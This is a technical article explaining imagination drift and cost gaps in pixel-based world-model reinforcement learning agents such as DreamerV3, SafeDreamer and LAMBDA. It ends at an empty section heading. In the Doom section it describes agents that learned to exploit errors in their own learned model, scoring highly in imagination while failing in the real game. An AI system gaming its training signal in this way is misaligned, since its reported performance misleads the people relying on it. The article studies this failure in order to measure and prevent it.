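# Imagination drift in latent world-model agents trained from pixels

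## How an agent trained from pixels learns from imagined futures

Imagination drift is the growing mismatch between the future that a learned model predicts for a series of actions and the future that those actions would really produce. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Many agents learn only from what happens when they act. World-model agents also train a network to predict how observations, rewards and costs will follow from actions, and then use the futures it generates to improve their policy, the rule that picks actions. This practice takes few resources, and a collision in it damages nothing, but the policy also adapts to the network's mistakes. Some of those mistakes hide a danger. For example, if the model predicts a clear path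 where there is a pillar, the policy can learn to take that path and the real robot will hit the pillar.

The best-known agents of this type belong to the Dreamer line, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019. The third generation, DreamerV3, is still the usual reference point. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as three networks that learn at the same time: a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and an actor that chooses the actions. Using the same settings throughout, it learned over 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extended this design with a second signal, cost, which marks unsafe events such as collisions.

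### From camera image to latent state

A 64-by-64-pixel colour image, the size that SafeDreamer receives in a simulated racing task, holds 12,288 numbers. Most of them matter little for the next decision, and predicting all of them many steps ahead would be slow. The agent therefore compresses each image, together with what it remembers, into a latent state with two parts. The recurrent part, h, is a vector that carries memory forward. The stochastic part, z, is a set of categorical variables whose values the agent samples from probabilities that a network computes. SafeDreamer uses 48 variables with 48 possible values each.

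The whole arrangement is a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Three of its equations matter most for drift:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

At each time step, the model first updates its memory from the previous latent state and the previous action, a, without using the current image, x. The encoder then combines the memory with x to produce the posterior, the latent state inferred with the image. A second network, the dynamics predictor, uses only the memory to produce the prior, the latent state predicted without the image. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) uses the terms "posterior" and "prior" in the same way.

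While the agent acts in the real environment, each new image helps correct the latent state. An imagined rollout has no new images, so the agent uses a sample from the prior in place of one from the posterior and computes the next memory from it. An error at step 3 then becomes part of the input at step 4, where the networks cannot distinguish it from accurate input.

### What the training loss rewards

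Several smaller networks read the latent state, s, which is simply h and z joined together. A decoder redraws the image, a reward model predicts the reward r, and in SafeDreamer a cost model predicts the immediate cost c. The world model learns from recordings of past experience by minimising one sum, which Huang and colleagues write in this form:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid s_t) + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\big] + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\big] \Big]
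$$

The first term rewards a latent state from which the decoder can reconstruct the image, and the next two reward correct predictions of reward and cost. The last two terms both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the posterior q and the prior p. In each, "sg" (stop-gradient) marks the distribution that training holds fixed. The first KL term holds the posterior fixed and trains the prior to predict it, while the second holds the prior fixed and trains the encoder to produce a posterior that is easy to predict. DreamerV3 gives the two KL terms weights of 1 and 0.1, has no cost term, and adds a term for predicting whether the episode continues.

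The last of these terms could lead the model to leave out hazards, because it penalizes every detail that is hard for the model to predict. Hafner and colleagues count this as an advantage, since complex scenes contain much that is irrelevant to control. But the term treats a small obstacle that comes and goes the same way as a flickering texture. Only the other terms can train the model to represent the obstacle, and only as far as it affects the picture, the reward or the cost in the recordings.

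The information the latent state keeps depends heavily on the image. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the DreamerV3 preprint, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) switched off one learning signal at a time on 14 tasks. They found that performance depended mainly on image reconstruction and much less on the gradients from reward and value prediction. This finding applies to the standard form of DreamerV3 and need not hold for every variant. *MuDreamer* (2024), for instance, does not reconstruct pixels.

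Low training loss is also weaker evidence against drift than it may seem. The prior at each step starts from a memory that real images have corrected up to the step before, so the KL terms measure only how well the model predicts one step ahead. No term compares the fifteenth state of an imagined rollout with what happened fifteen steps later. DreamerV3 also stops minimizing either KL term once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), to focus training on reconstruction and reward. One-step mismatches below that threshold go uncorrected and can accumulate over a rollout.

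### Practice inside the model

To train its policy, the agent computes the posterior for a recorded moment and runs the model forward from there. The actor picks an action from the latent state, the prior supplies the next latent state, the reward and cost models predict reward and cost, and the actor picks again. SafeDreamer does this for 15 steps and DreamerV3 for 16. The actor learns only from these imagined states. DreamerV3's critic also learns from recorded trajectories, at a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined ones.

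Fifteen steps is short compared with the future that the agent is supposed to care about. DreamerV3 discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 200 steps away still counts for more than half. The critics cover the part that the rollout leaves out. SafeDreamer has a critic for reward and a cost critic, which predicts total future cost, and it estimates the long-run cost of an imagined state by working backwards from the end of the rollout:

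$$
C_t = c_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, C_{t+1}\big], \qquad C_{15} = V(s_{15})
$$

Here V is the cost critic, γ is the discount of 0.997, and λ, which SafeDreamer sets at 0.95, controls the balance between the imagined costs and the critic's estimates. With these values, the critic's estimate for the last state, s₁₅, has a weight of about 0.49 in the estimate for the first state. The last state is also the most steps removed from a real image. An error there can therefore affect the estimates for the whole rollout and make the agent underrate dangers well beyond step 15.

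### What later versions changed

Up to DreamerV3, changes mostly affected the form of the latent state and the stability of training. According to *MuDreamer*, DreamerV2 replaced Gaussian latent variables with categorical ones, and DreamerV3 added normalisation and a logarithm-like rescaling of rewards and values so that the same settings would work across tasks.

Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), replaces the RSSM with a tokenizer, which compresses video frames, and a large transformer, which predicts the next compressed frame by removing noise from it in four passes. The tokenizer is trained first and then frozen, so no KL term pulls the encoder towards what is predictable. Several other design choices are meant to reduce drift. The transformer predicts the clean frame, because the more usual target in video generation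 produced subtle errors that accumulated over long sequences. Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated before feeding them back to the transformer, which makes the transformer more tolerant of errors in them. The policy trains on extra recordings of successful play, but the transformer learns dynamics from evenly sampled recordings, because a model trained mostly on successes would tend to predict success.

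Dreamer 4 can still drift. It keeps 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Human players completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks inside the model, compared with 5 of 16 for the best earlier model. This tests whether the model lets a task succeed, but does not replay the same keystrokes in the real game. The policy also learns entirely from a fixed set of recordings. A DreamerV3 agent that exploits an error in its model will sooner or later act on it, fail, and record the failure as new training data. Dreamer 4 gets no such correction during training, and it has no cost model.

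Most of what researchers know about drift and safety still comes from studying the RSSM. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026) still presents DreamerV3 as a representative latent world-model framework, and SafeDreamer shares DreamerV3's architecture.

### A cost limit that the agent checks in imagination

Safety researchers usually treat reward and cost as separate quantities and require the agent to collect as much reward as possible while keeping expected cost at or below a limit b.

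$$
\max_\pi\; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b
$$

J^R and J^C are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost when policy π acts in the real environment. If the two were combined into a single number, enough reward could offset the cost of a collision. The constraint prevents this, at least on average.

An agent that practises in a model cannot evaluate J^C directly. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the environment with the learned model, φ, and maximise J^R_φ while keeping J^C_φ at or below b. The limit is the same, but both the next state and the cost now come from the model. A policy can stay within the limit in the model but exceed it in the environment, and the imagined rollout will not show the violation.

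The planning version of SafeDreamer checks whether a candidate plan is safe by adding up the imagined costs over 15 steps, dividing by 15 and multiplying by the length of an episode. With 1,000-step episodes and SafeDreamer's cost limit of 2, a plan passes if its imagined costs total less than 0.03 (ignoring the discount). One predicted collision with a cost of 1 scales up to about 67, so the agent rejects the plan. If the model fails to predict the collision, the same plan scores 0 and passes.

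False alarms are easier to notice than missed dangers. Huang and colleagues set the cost limit above zero because their cost models tend to output a very small positive number even in completely safe states. With a limit of zero, the planner might reject every plan, and the agent would visibly freeze. A missed danger goes unnoticed until the real robot encounters it. The true cost enters the recordings only then, and the cost model can learn from it. In some versions, the true cost also raises the penalty that the agent attaches to cost.

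### Measuring drift and the cost gap

Measuring the error in an imagined future requires running the same actions from the same starting point in both the model and the environment. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) did this for RSSM agents on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They let the model imagine 50 steps, ran the resulting actions in the simulator, and compared the two results step by step.

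The errors in an imagined rollout depend partly on where the actions come from. In a closed-loop rollout, the policy reacts to each imagined state, as it does in Dreamer's training. In an open-loop rollout, the model follows a fixed list of actions whatever state it reaches. Hafner and colleagues' video predictions for DreamerV3 are open-loop: the model sees 5 frames and all the actions, then predicts 45 further frames. A closed-loop rollout adds another source of error because a wrong state can cause the policy to choose a wrong action, which leads to a state that the fixed list would never have reached. Berger and colleagues used a third type as a baseline, the posterior-informed rollout, in which the model predicts only one step before a real image corrects it.

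Latent states have no units, so they also have to be decoded before they can be compared with the true positions. Berger and colleagues trained an additional decoder to read body positions from the latent state. They define the state error as the average absolute difference between these readings and the true positions at each step. This error includes the decoder's own mistakes, and they acknowledge that such readings are of limited quality. The posterior-informed baseline helps account for those mistakes because it passes through the same decoder.

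For reward they used a signed difference, predicted reward minus the reward that the simulator returned. The same subtraction applied to cost gives the cost gap:

$$
G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat c_t - c_t)
$$

where ĉ is the imagined cost and c the real cost of the same action sequence. A negative gap means that the model missed danger. A positive gap means false alarms. The sum can also deceive, since an imagined collision at step 3 cancels a real one at step 10, so the costs at each step are worth keeping as well.

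A single pair of runs is weak evidence of the cost gap, because both the model and the policy may involve chance. Berger and colleagues therefore generated ten rollouts from each starting state they examined. Replay also differs from deployment. A deployed robot sees the real pillar approaching and may steer away, whereas a replayed list of actions continues straight ahead. The cost gap therefore measures the error in the policy's training signal, not how many accidents the trained policy will have.

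### Two rollouts of fifteen steps

An invented example shows why both numbers are needed. A point-sized robot moves 8 cm per step past a circular hazard with a radius of 30 cm, and each step inside the circle carries a penalty of 1. In the imagined rollout, the robot passes 2 cm outside the edge. The real robot pulls towards the hazard by 0.4 cm per step, which the model has not learned. The steps around the closest approach are as follows.

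| Step | State error | Imagined position | Real position | Imagined cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 cm | 5.8 cm outside | 2.9 cm outside | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.6 cm | 3.0 cm outside | 0.5 cm inside | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.0 cm | 2.0 cm outside | 2.0 cm inside | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 4.4 cm | 3.0 cm outside | 1.3 cm inside | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 4.8 cm | 5.8 cm outside | 1.6 cm outside | 0 | 0 |

All other steps have zero cost in both runs. Over the 15 steps, the state error averages 3.2 cm and ends at 6 cm, on a path of 120 cm. Most engineers would call that a good model. But the imagined cost is 0 and the real cost is 3, so the cost gap is −3. An agent with a strict cost limit would have approved the plan.

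If the robot is on an empty floor and the model misses a sharp turn of about 77 degrees at the start, the imagined and real paths separate by 10 cm per step. The state error averages 80 cm, 25 times as much as in the previous example, and reaches 150 cm at the end. Neither path touches a hazard, so the imagined and real costs are both zero, and so is the cost gap.

Anyone who ranked the two rollouts by state error would repair the second and trust the first. But the second rollout's cost gap is zero partly by luck, because the same missed turn next to a hazard could produce a large one. A test that starts only on empty floors will not reveal this. The cost gap describes only the places where the test was run, so a cautious tester starts some rollouts close to hazards.

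### Three places where the error can start

In the example, the model's dynamics were wrong. The latent state represented the robot and the hazard correctly at the start, but the prior then moved the robot along a slightly wrong path. Real images correct this kind of error, so a tester can recognise it if a posterior-informed rollout stays accurate while a rollout using only the prior diverges from the true trajectory. The divergence may be hard to detect from the imagined states alone, because drifting rollouts can return to states that look familiar.

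The encoder may also have dropped a detail. If the image shows a hazard but the posterior does not contain it, even perfect dynamics will predict a safe passage. New images do not help, because the encoder drops the same detail every time. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, connects this with the distinction between a state that suffices for the task and one that suffices for safety. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that the agent needs to choose the safe action. A latent state that merges them is enough to predict reward but not enough to choose that action. The test is whether a classifier trained to detect the hazard from the posterior can do so.

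A fact may also be missing because the image never contained it. A hot pan and a cold pan can produce identical pixels, and no encoder can tell them apart from one picture. The remedy is another sensor or an earlier image that showed the difference. Hidden objects are a borderline case because an earlier image may have shown them. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle that is now out of sight. The robot's internal state has lost the obstacle's location, so the planner chooses a path through it. The recurrent memory should have kept the location if an earlier image showed the obstacle, but better memory would not help if the obstacle never came into view.

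State error detects wrong dynamics well but is poor at detecting the other two. If it covers only the robot's own position, as in the measurements by Berger and colleagues, a model can predict every movement exactly, and so have zero state error, but still have a cost gap of −3 because its predictions leave out the hazard.

A clean-looking decoded frame, the picture that the decoder draws from an imagined latent state, does not show that the imagined cost is accurate. Papers print these frames because people can read them. But the decoder and the cost model are separate networks that read the same latent state, and each may use different parts of it. The decoder can draw a pillar from a faint trace that has no effect on the predicted cost, or omit a pillar that still affects it, since a few missing pixels barely change the reconstruction term. The actor and the critics never receive the decoded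 frame. For tasks with a short list of measurements as input instead of images, however, Huang and colleagues compute cost from the reconstructed measurements, so the decoder's output directly determines the cost. For an agent that works from pixels, the imagined cost has to be checked against the real one separately.

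## The Doom agent that was safe only in its own model

In the invented example, the robot ran into its model's error by chance. An agent that trains inside a model can also learn to exploit such errors, because training favours any behaviour that raises the imagined score. The first clear case from pixels was in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a video game without any practice in the real game. Some early versions survived by moving in ways that stopped the modelled monsters from firing.

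The worry that agents would exploit their models predates the Doom agent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces this use of "exploit" to at least 1996, but the phrase "model exploitation" only to Ha and Schmidhuber's work and a 2019 paper. The Doom case stands out because the exploit was visible on screen and Ha and Schmidhuber reported scores in both the model and the real game.

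### A small controller inside a learned game

The agent played Take Cover, a level in VizDoom, which is a version of Doom for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The player earns one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute). An average score above 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task. A fatal hit ends the episode, and the task has no separate cost signal, so the model's prediction of death serves as a cost model.

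The agent has three parts. An image autoencoder, V, compresses each 64-by-64-pixel frame into 64 numbers, z. A recurrent network, M, takes z, the action and its own memory, and predicts the next z and the probability that the player dies. If that probability passes 50%, the imagined episode ends. The controller, C, chooses the move from a weighted sum of its inputs.

M predicts a distribution over possible next frames. For each number in z, it outputs a weighted mixture of five Gaussians (bell curves). Ha and Schmidhuber chose a mixture because the game contains random events with distinct outcomes, such as whether a monster fires or waits. A single bell curve would tend to blur these outcomes together.

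Dreamer agents keep adding real experience as they learn, but Ha and Schmidhuber collected theirs once. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train V and then M. An evolutionary algorithm then trained C entirely inside M. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, reports that the algorithm tried 64 controllers per generation and scored each by its average survival time over 16 imagined episodes. Ha's guide to the code, *world models experiments* (2018), mentions a run of close to 1,800 generations, although 200 were enough for decent results. The longer run included about 1.8 million imagined episodes, so even a rare error in M had many chances to help a controller survive, and the algorithm favored controllers that survived longer.

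### Monsters that never fired

In some imagined episodes, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. In others, a fireball began to form and the controller's movements made it disappear. No move in the real game can do this, so the vanishing fireball is a hallucination. The absence of fireballs is harder to classify from a single rollout, since it can also happen by chance.

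Ha and Schmidhuber observed this behaviour directly, but they did not report how often it occurred and did not replay the same actions in the real game. They attribute it to states far from the training data. The random player survived for only about 210 steps on average, while an imagined episode could last ten times as long. *Deep SPI* (2025) calls the general problem "out-of-trajectory", meaning that a model's accuracy is known only on average over the recordings, and the model can be unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently from the recorded player.

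*World Models* also points to what the controller could see. In the Doom task, C received the 64 numbers of z and all 1,024 numbers of M's memory, so about 94% of its inputs came from that memory. A human player sees the screen but not the variables that the game engine uses to decide when a monster fires. In the imagined game, M's memory serves the same function as those variables, so C could learn which patterns in it came before a fireball and which movements changed them. In the real game, C still receives M's memory, but the memory no longer affects the monsters.

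This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it in Doom by withholding the memory from C. A controller that received only z could still find movements that suppress fireballs by chance, because its actions feed into M either way. Access to the memory can also help when C has no simulation to exploit. In a car-racing task in the same paper, where C trained in the real environment, adding M's memory to its inputs raised the average score from 632 to 906. Dreamer's actor also receives its model's memory as input.

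*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such incidents, groups the Doom agent with programs that exploited faults in hand-written simulators, such as hide-and-seek players that learned to "surf" on boxes. A programmer can look for the faulty rule in a physics engine and rewrite it. M contains no written rule about fireballs, so Ha and Schmidhuber left M unchanged and changed how they sampled predictions from it.

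### What temperature does

The temperature, τ, controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber took it from earlier work on generating drawings, *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017), which gives the adjustment as:

$$
\pi_k(\tau) = \frac{e^{\ell_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}, \qquad \sigma_k^2(\tau) = \tau\,\sigma_k^2
$$

Here ℓ is the network's raw score for bell curve k, π is the curve's weight in the mixture, and σ² is its variance. At τ = 1, the prediction stays as M learned it. Raising the temperature τ widens every curve and evens out their weights, which makes unlikely outcomes more probable. Lowering it does the opposite.

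As a simplified example, suppose M assigns a 5% chance to a new fireball and 95% to none. At a temperature of 1.30, the chance of a fireball rises to about 9%. At 0.50 it drops to about 0.3%, and at 0.10 to around one in six trillion. Ha and Schmidhuber saw the same effect in the trained model, where the monsters failed to fire at 0.10 whatever the agent did.

They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the real game. Scores are the average number of steps survived, and the ± figures show the spread between episodes.

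| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Model minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

For comparison, a random player scored 210 ± 108 and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58. The two scores behind the last column come from separate episodes in which the controller reacted to different events, so the column is not strictly a cost gap. Its sign is also reversed because the score measures survival, so a positive number means the model understated the danger.

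The most predictable model, at temperature 0.10, produced the best imagined score and the worst real one. The controller came close to the maximum in the model but did no better than random movement in the real game. Unlike the vanishing fireballs, this failure did not require the controller to exploit anything. If no monster ever fires, almost every policy gets a perfect score, so training does not favour dodging. At temperature 1.00 the fireballs are back, but the model still overstates survival by 277 steps. Exploits may account for some of that difference, but we cannot separate them from ordinary prediction errors using the scores alone.

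At a temperature of 1.15, the model was more dangerous than the actual game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the imagined game was so erratic that the controller learned less, and its score in the actual game barely cleared the threshold of 750. Its results were also much more consistent than at 1.15, which Ha and Schmidhuber describe as a less risky strategy. One standard deviation below the mean is 614 steps at 1.30 and 536 at 1.15, so someone more concerned with avoiding early deaths than with average survival might prefer the higher temperature.

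Anyone choosing a temperature by the imagined scores would have wrongly picked 0.10. Finding 1.15 took 500 test episodes in the real game, spread across the five settings. A death in Doom only means restarting the game, but a robot's engineers would have to pay for real trials of the bad settings as well as the good ones.

### Noise does not repair the model

Randomness works against exploits that depend on a precise series of movements. An exploit that needs 20 steps in a row to go as planned succeeds in 82% of attempts if each step works 99% of the time, but in only 12% if each works 90% of the time, and ordinary dodging may then be the better strategy. Raising the temperature doesn't change M's weights, however, so it can make a fireball more likely only if M already represents one as a possible outcome. If M has never learned that monsters fire in some situation, no sample will include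 a fireball there, and the controller can rely on that omission at any temperature.

An independent test on the same level casts some doubt on how much the defence helps. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, trained controllers inside a similar model without adjusting the temperature and scored 849 over 1,000 real episodes, close to Ha and Schmidhuber's 868 at a temperature of 1.00, but they report that they could not reproduce the temperature results. In his guide, Ha sets the temperature at 1.25 and tells readers to expect a real average of over 900. The improvement from 868 to 1,092 is therefore less certain than the collapse at low temperatures, which the formula helps to explain.

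Wellmer and Kwok argue that raising the temperature only makes the single imagined environment noisier. They instead train M with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units, and keep it on while the controller practises. Each step then follows slightly different dynamics, so an exploit has to work in many versions of the model. This raised the Doom score from 849 to 933.

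The difference was larger in car racing, where Wellmer and Kwok also trained the controller entirely inside the model. With the basic model, the controller scored 388 in the real environment. Adding a little noise raised the score to 442, and adding a lot cut it to 180. Dropout raised it to 610, even though the model trained with dropout predicted held-out recordings less accurately. Varying the model can evidently protect a policy without improving the model's predictions. But switching between two separately trained models at every step gave a score of −77, which Wellmer and Kwok attribute partly to the models' incompatible memories.

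A theoretical result suggests why no amount of noise can rule exploits out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$
J_{\text{model}}(\pi) > J_{\text{model}}(\pi') \quad\text{while}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi) < J_{\text{real}}(\pi')
$$

J is the expected total reward. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or one of the two environments gives every policy the same score. The theorem also applies to a noisier model, because that model is still imperfect. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and the ranking error it guarantees may be trivially small.

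*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also works out how accurate a model must be to rule out large mistakes. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two policies can be misranked by more than ε in both environments if

$$
\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}
$$

where γ is the discount and δ is the model's largest one-step error, measured as the total variation distance between predicted and real outcomes. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, the left side is about 333. Tolerating mistakes of up to a tenth of the maximum return would then require a one-step error below about 0.03% for every state and action. Many models with larger errors will still produce good policies, but this guarantee does not cover them.

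### Correction after the fact

Ha and Schmidhuber expected a single batch of random recordings to be enough only for simple tasks. For harder ones they proposed a loop: run the controller in the real environment, save what happens, retrain M on it, retrain C inside M, and repeat. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) had already pointed out that a policy computed from a model often behaves very differently from the policy that collected the data, and proposed collecting more data with the new policy. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) used such a loop with neural networks. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), an early successor that also learned games from images, ran its latest policy in the real game in every round. Training used about 100,000 real interactions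 and 15 million simulated ones.

Such a loop, like DreamerV3's continual recording, can correct the errors that the policy exploits. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compared agents that gathered their own data with agents that learned from another agent's recordings. The agents that gathered their own data kept collecting it where the model predicted high reward and might be wrong. For the agents that learned from recordings, the gap between imagined and real rollouts persisted.

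*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot's policy that exploited a world model trained on 16.5 hours of recordings. In one imagined rollout, the robot's hand stayed well away from a box, but an "invisible force" pulled the box towards it. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot, added the new recordings to the old ones and continued training the model. The exploit no longer appears in the example rollouts they show.

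The robot had to attempt the impossible action before the model could learn that it was impossible. This does no harm when a box stays where it is, but if the model had predicted that a pillar would slide out of the way, the robot would have had to hit the pillar to correct it. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robots in imagination, gives hardware damage and safety as reasons to avoid trial and error in the real world. One collision may not be enough, because the retrained policy can find a different error. Ha and Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding the agent for visiting places where M predicts badly. That would speed up the correction, but in a safety task some of those places are likely to be dangerous.

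*RENEW* (2026) tries to repair the model before the agent acts. It asks people to compare imagined rollouts, focusing on transitions where the model's epistemic uncertainty is high, and trains the model on their preferences. The method targets coarse violations of physics that people recognise at once, such as a fireball that vanishes in mid-air. A pillar drawn 4 cm from its true position would probably be too subtle.

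## Safety Gym: what LAMBDA and SafeDreamer reported

The Doom agent's only training signal was survival, so Ha and Schmidhuber could not ask it to score well and also stay within a limit on danger. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, has separate signals for the two. A robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost for touching things it should avoid. Two agents, LAMBDA (2022) and SafeDreamer (2023), learned such tasks from camera images, practising mostly inside a world model. In the simulator, which is the robot's real environment, LAMBDA kept its cost below the benchmark's limit and SafeDreamer brought its cost close to zero. A cost limit that an agent enforces in imagination can therefore also hold in the real environment. It is much harder to tell from these experiments how accurate the imagined costs were.

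### The tasks and the limit

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) tested LAMBDA on six tasks. The robot sees only a 64-by-64-pixel colour image from its own point of view. In the Goal tasks, it must reach a marked spot, and a new spot appears each time it succeeds. In the Push task, it must move a box to the spot, and in the Button task, it must press the current target button. Each task's name starts with the robot used. Point turns and moves on a flat surface, Car steers with two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks.

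Each step of unsafe contact has a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a robot can spend 2.5% of its time touching obstacles and still satisfy the constraint. The camera has a restricted field of view, and the goal and the obstacles are often outside it.

### Five models and the highest forecast

LAMBDA adds a cost model and a cost critic to the recurrent state-space model of the first Dreamer agent. The cost model classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. The robot makes fewer unsafe contacts as it improves, so LAMBDA gives the unsafe examples extra weight in training.

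To allow for errors in the world model, LAMBDA consults five versions of it. A method called SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the network weights that the model passes through during one training run, and LAMBDA draws five sets of weights from that distribution. The distribution approximates a Bayesian posterior over models, which is a different thing from the posterior latent state. Each of the five models then imagines 15 steps from the same latent state under the same policy. The critics turn each rollout into one estimate of total reward and one of total cost, and LAMBDA keeps the highest of each:

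$$
\hat J^R = \max_{j=1,\dots,5} J^R(\pi,\theta_j), \qquad \hat J^C = \max_{j=1,\dots,5} J^C(\pi,\theta_j)
$$

Here θ is the weights of one sampled model, and the two maxima may come from different models. The high reward estimate encourages the robot to try behaviour that might earn more reward, while the high cost estimate discourages behaviour if even one model predicts a high cost. When As and colleagues averaged the five forecasts instead, the policies were generally less safe and earned less reward, and the agent never learned PointButton1.

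LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty. The policy maximises the reward estimate minus Ψ, where

$$
\Psi = \lambda_p(\hat J^C - b) + \frac{\mu}{2}(\hat J^C - b)^2, \qquad \lambda_p \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_p + \mu(\hat J^C - b)\big)
$$

The multiplier λ_p determines how heavily LAMBDA penalizes cost, b is the cost limit, and μ grows slowly during training. λ_p rises while the estimated cost exceeds b and falls when the estimate is below b. If λ_p would fall below zero, LAMBDA sets it to zero and holds the penalty constant.

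Every quantity in the update to λ_p comes from the model. A real collision can raise λ_p only after the cost model has learned from the recorded collision. The policy depends heavily on these estimates, since LAMBDA trains on about 12 million imagined steps for every real episode.

### Six limits met, one task failed

Yarden As and colleagues measured the final policies over ten episodes with learning switched off. The last column below shows their cost rate over all of training, converted to contacts per 1,000 steps.

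| Task | Reward | Real cost (limit 25) | Cost per 1,000 steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison to stay below the limit on all six tasks. Constrained Policy Optimization, which learns without a world model, exceeded it on every task. LAMBDA needed 1 or 2 million real steps, compared with 10 million for most of the model-free results and 100 million for Doggo.

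The final costs don't measure how safe the agent was during training. On five of the six tasks, the average cost over training was above 25 per 1,000 steps. Yarden As and colleagues name safety during learning as an open problem and suggest that an agent with prior knowledge of which states are unsafe might learn to avoid them from imagined experience alone.

LAMBDA failed in a different way on PointPush1. The robot stayed within the cost limit but hardly ever moved the box to the goal. A version of LAMBDA with no cost penalty failed too, so excessive caution does not explain the failure. In their Appendix D, As and colleagues attribute it to the box hiding the goal while the robot pushes. To test this, they made the box partly transparent and trained LAMBDA again, and it solved the task safely.

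This is better evidence than a guess from a poor score, because changing the suspected cause changed the result. It also suggests that the dynamics were not the main problem, since the physics of pushing a box stayed the same. It does not show whether the memory lost the goal's position after the box covered the goal or whether the policy failed to use a position that the memory still held. The box would hide an obstacle in the same way it hid the goal, but nobody tested that.

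### When all five models miss the hazard

Taking the highest of five cost estimates helps when the models disagree. If four of them estimate a cost of 0 and the fifth estimates 40, LAMBDA uses 40, which is over the limit. If all five miss the hazard, the calculation is

$$
\max(0, 0, 0, 0, 0) = 0
$$

and the penalty treats the path as safe.

How often all five of LAMBDA's models miss the same hazard depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each model misses a certain hazard 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, all five would miss it together in about 0.2% of cases. But the five models come from one training run on the same recordings, and they all start from one latent state inferred by a single encoder. If the encoder dropped the hazard, all five start without it, and the chance of a joint miss could stay close to 30%. As and colleagues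 do not report how often their models agreed on a wrong forecast, but they do state that the method assumes the true dynamics lie within the set of plausible models. Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness when shared data mislead every member.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) had already tried another form of pessimism in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They add a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost and adjust the penalty's weight during training according to the real cost. Real collisions can therefore raise the penalty on uncertain plans in general, which LAMBDA's Lagrange multiplier update does not do. In theory, a policy that keeps the penalized cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it, provided that the uncertainty estimate is large enough to cover the model's error. Where the model is wrong and its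 estimated uncertainty is close to zero, even a much larger weight adds very little to the predicted cost.

### How SafeDreamer picks an action

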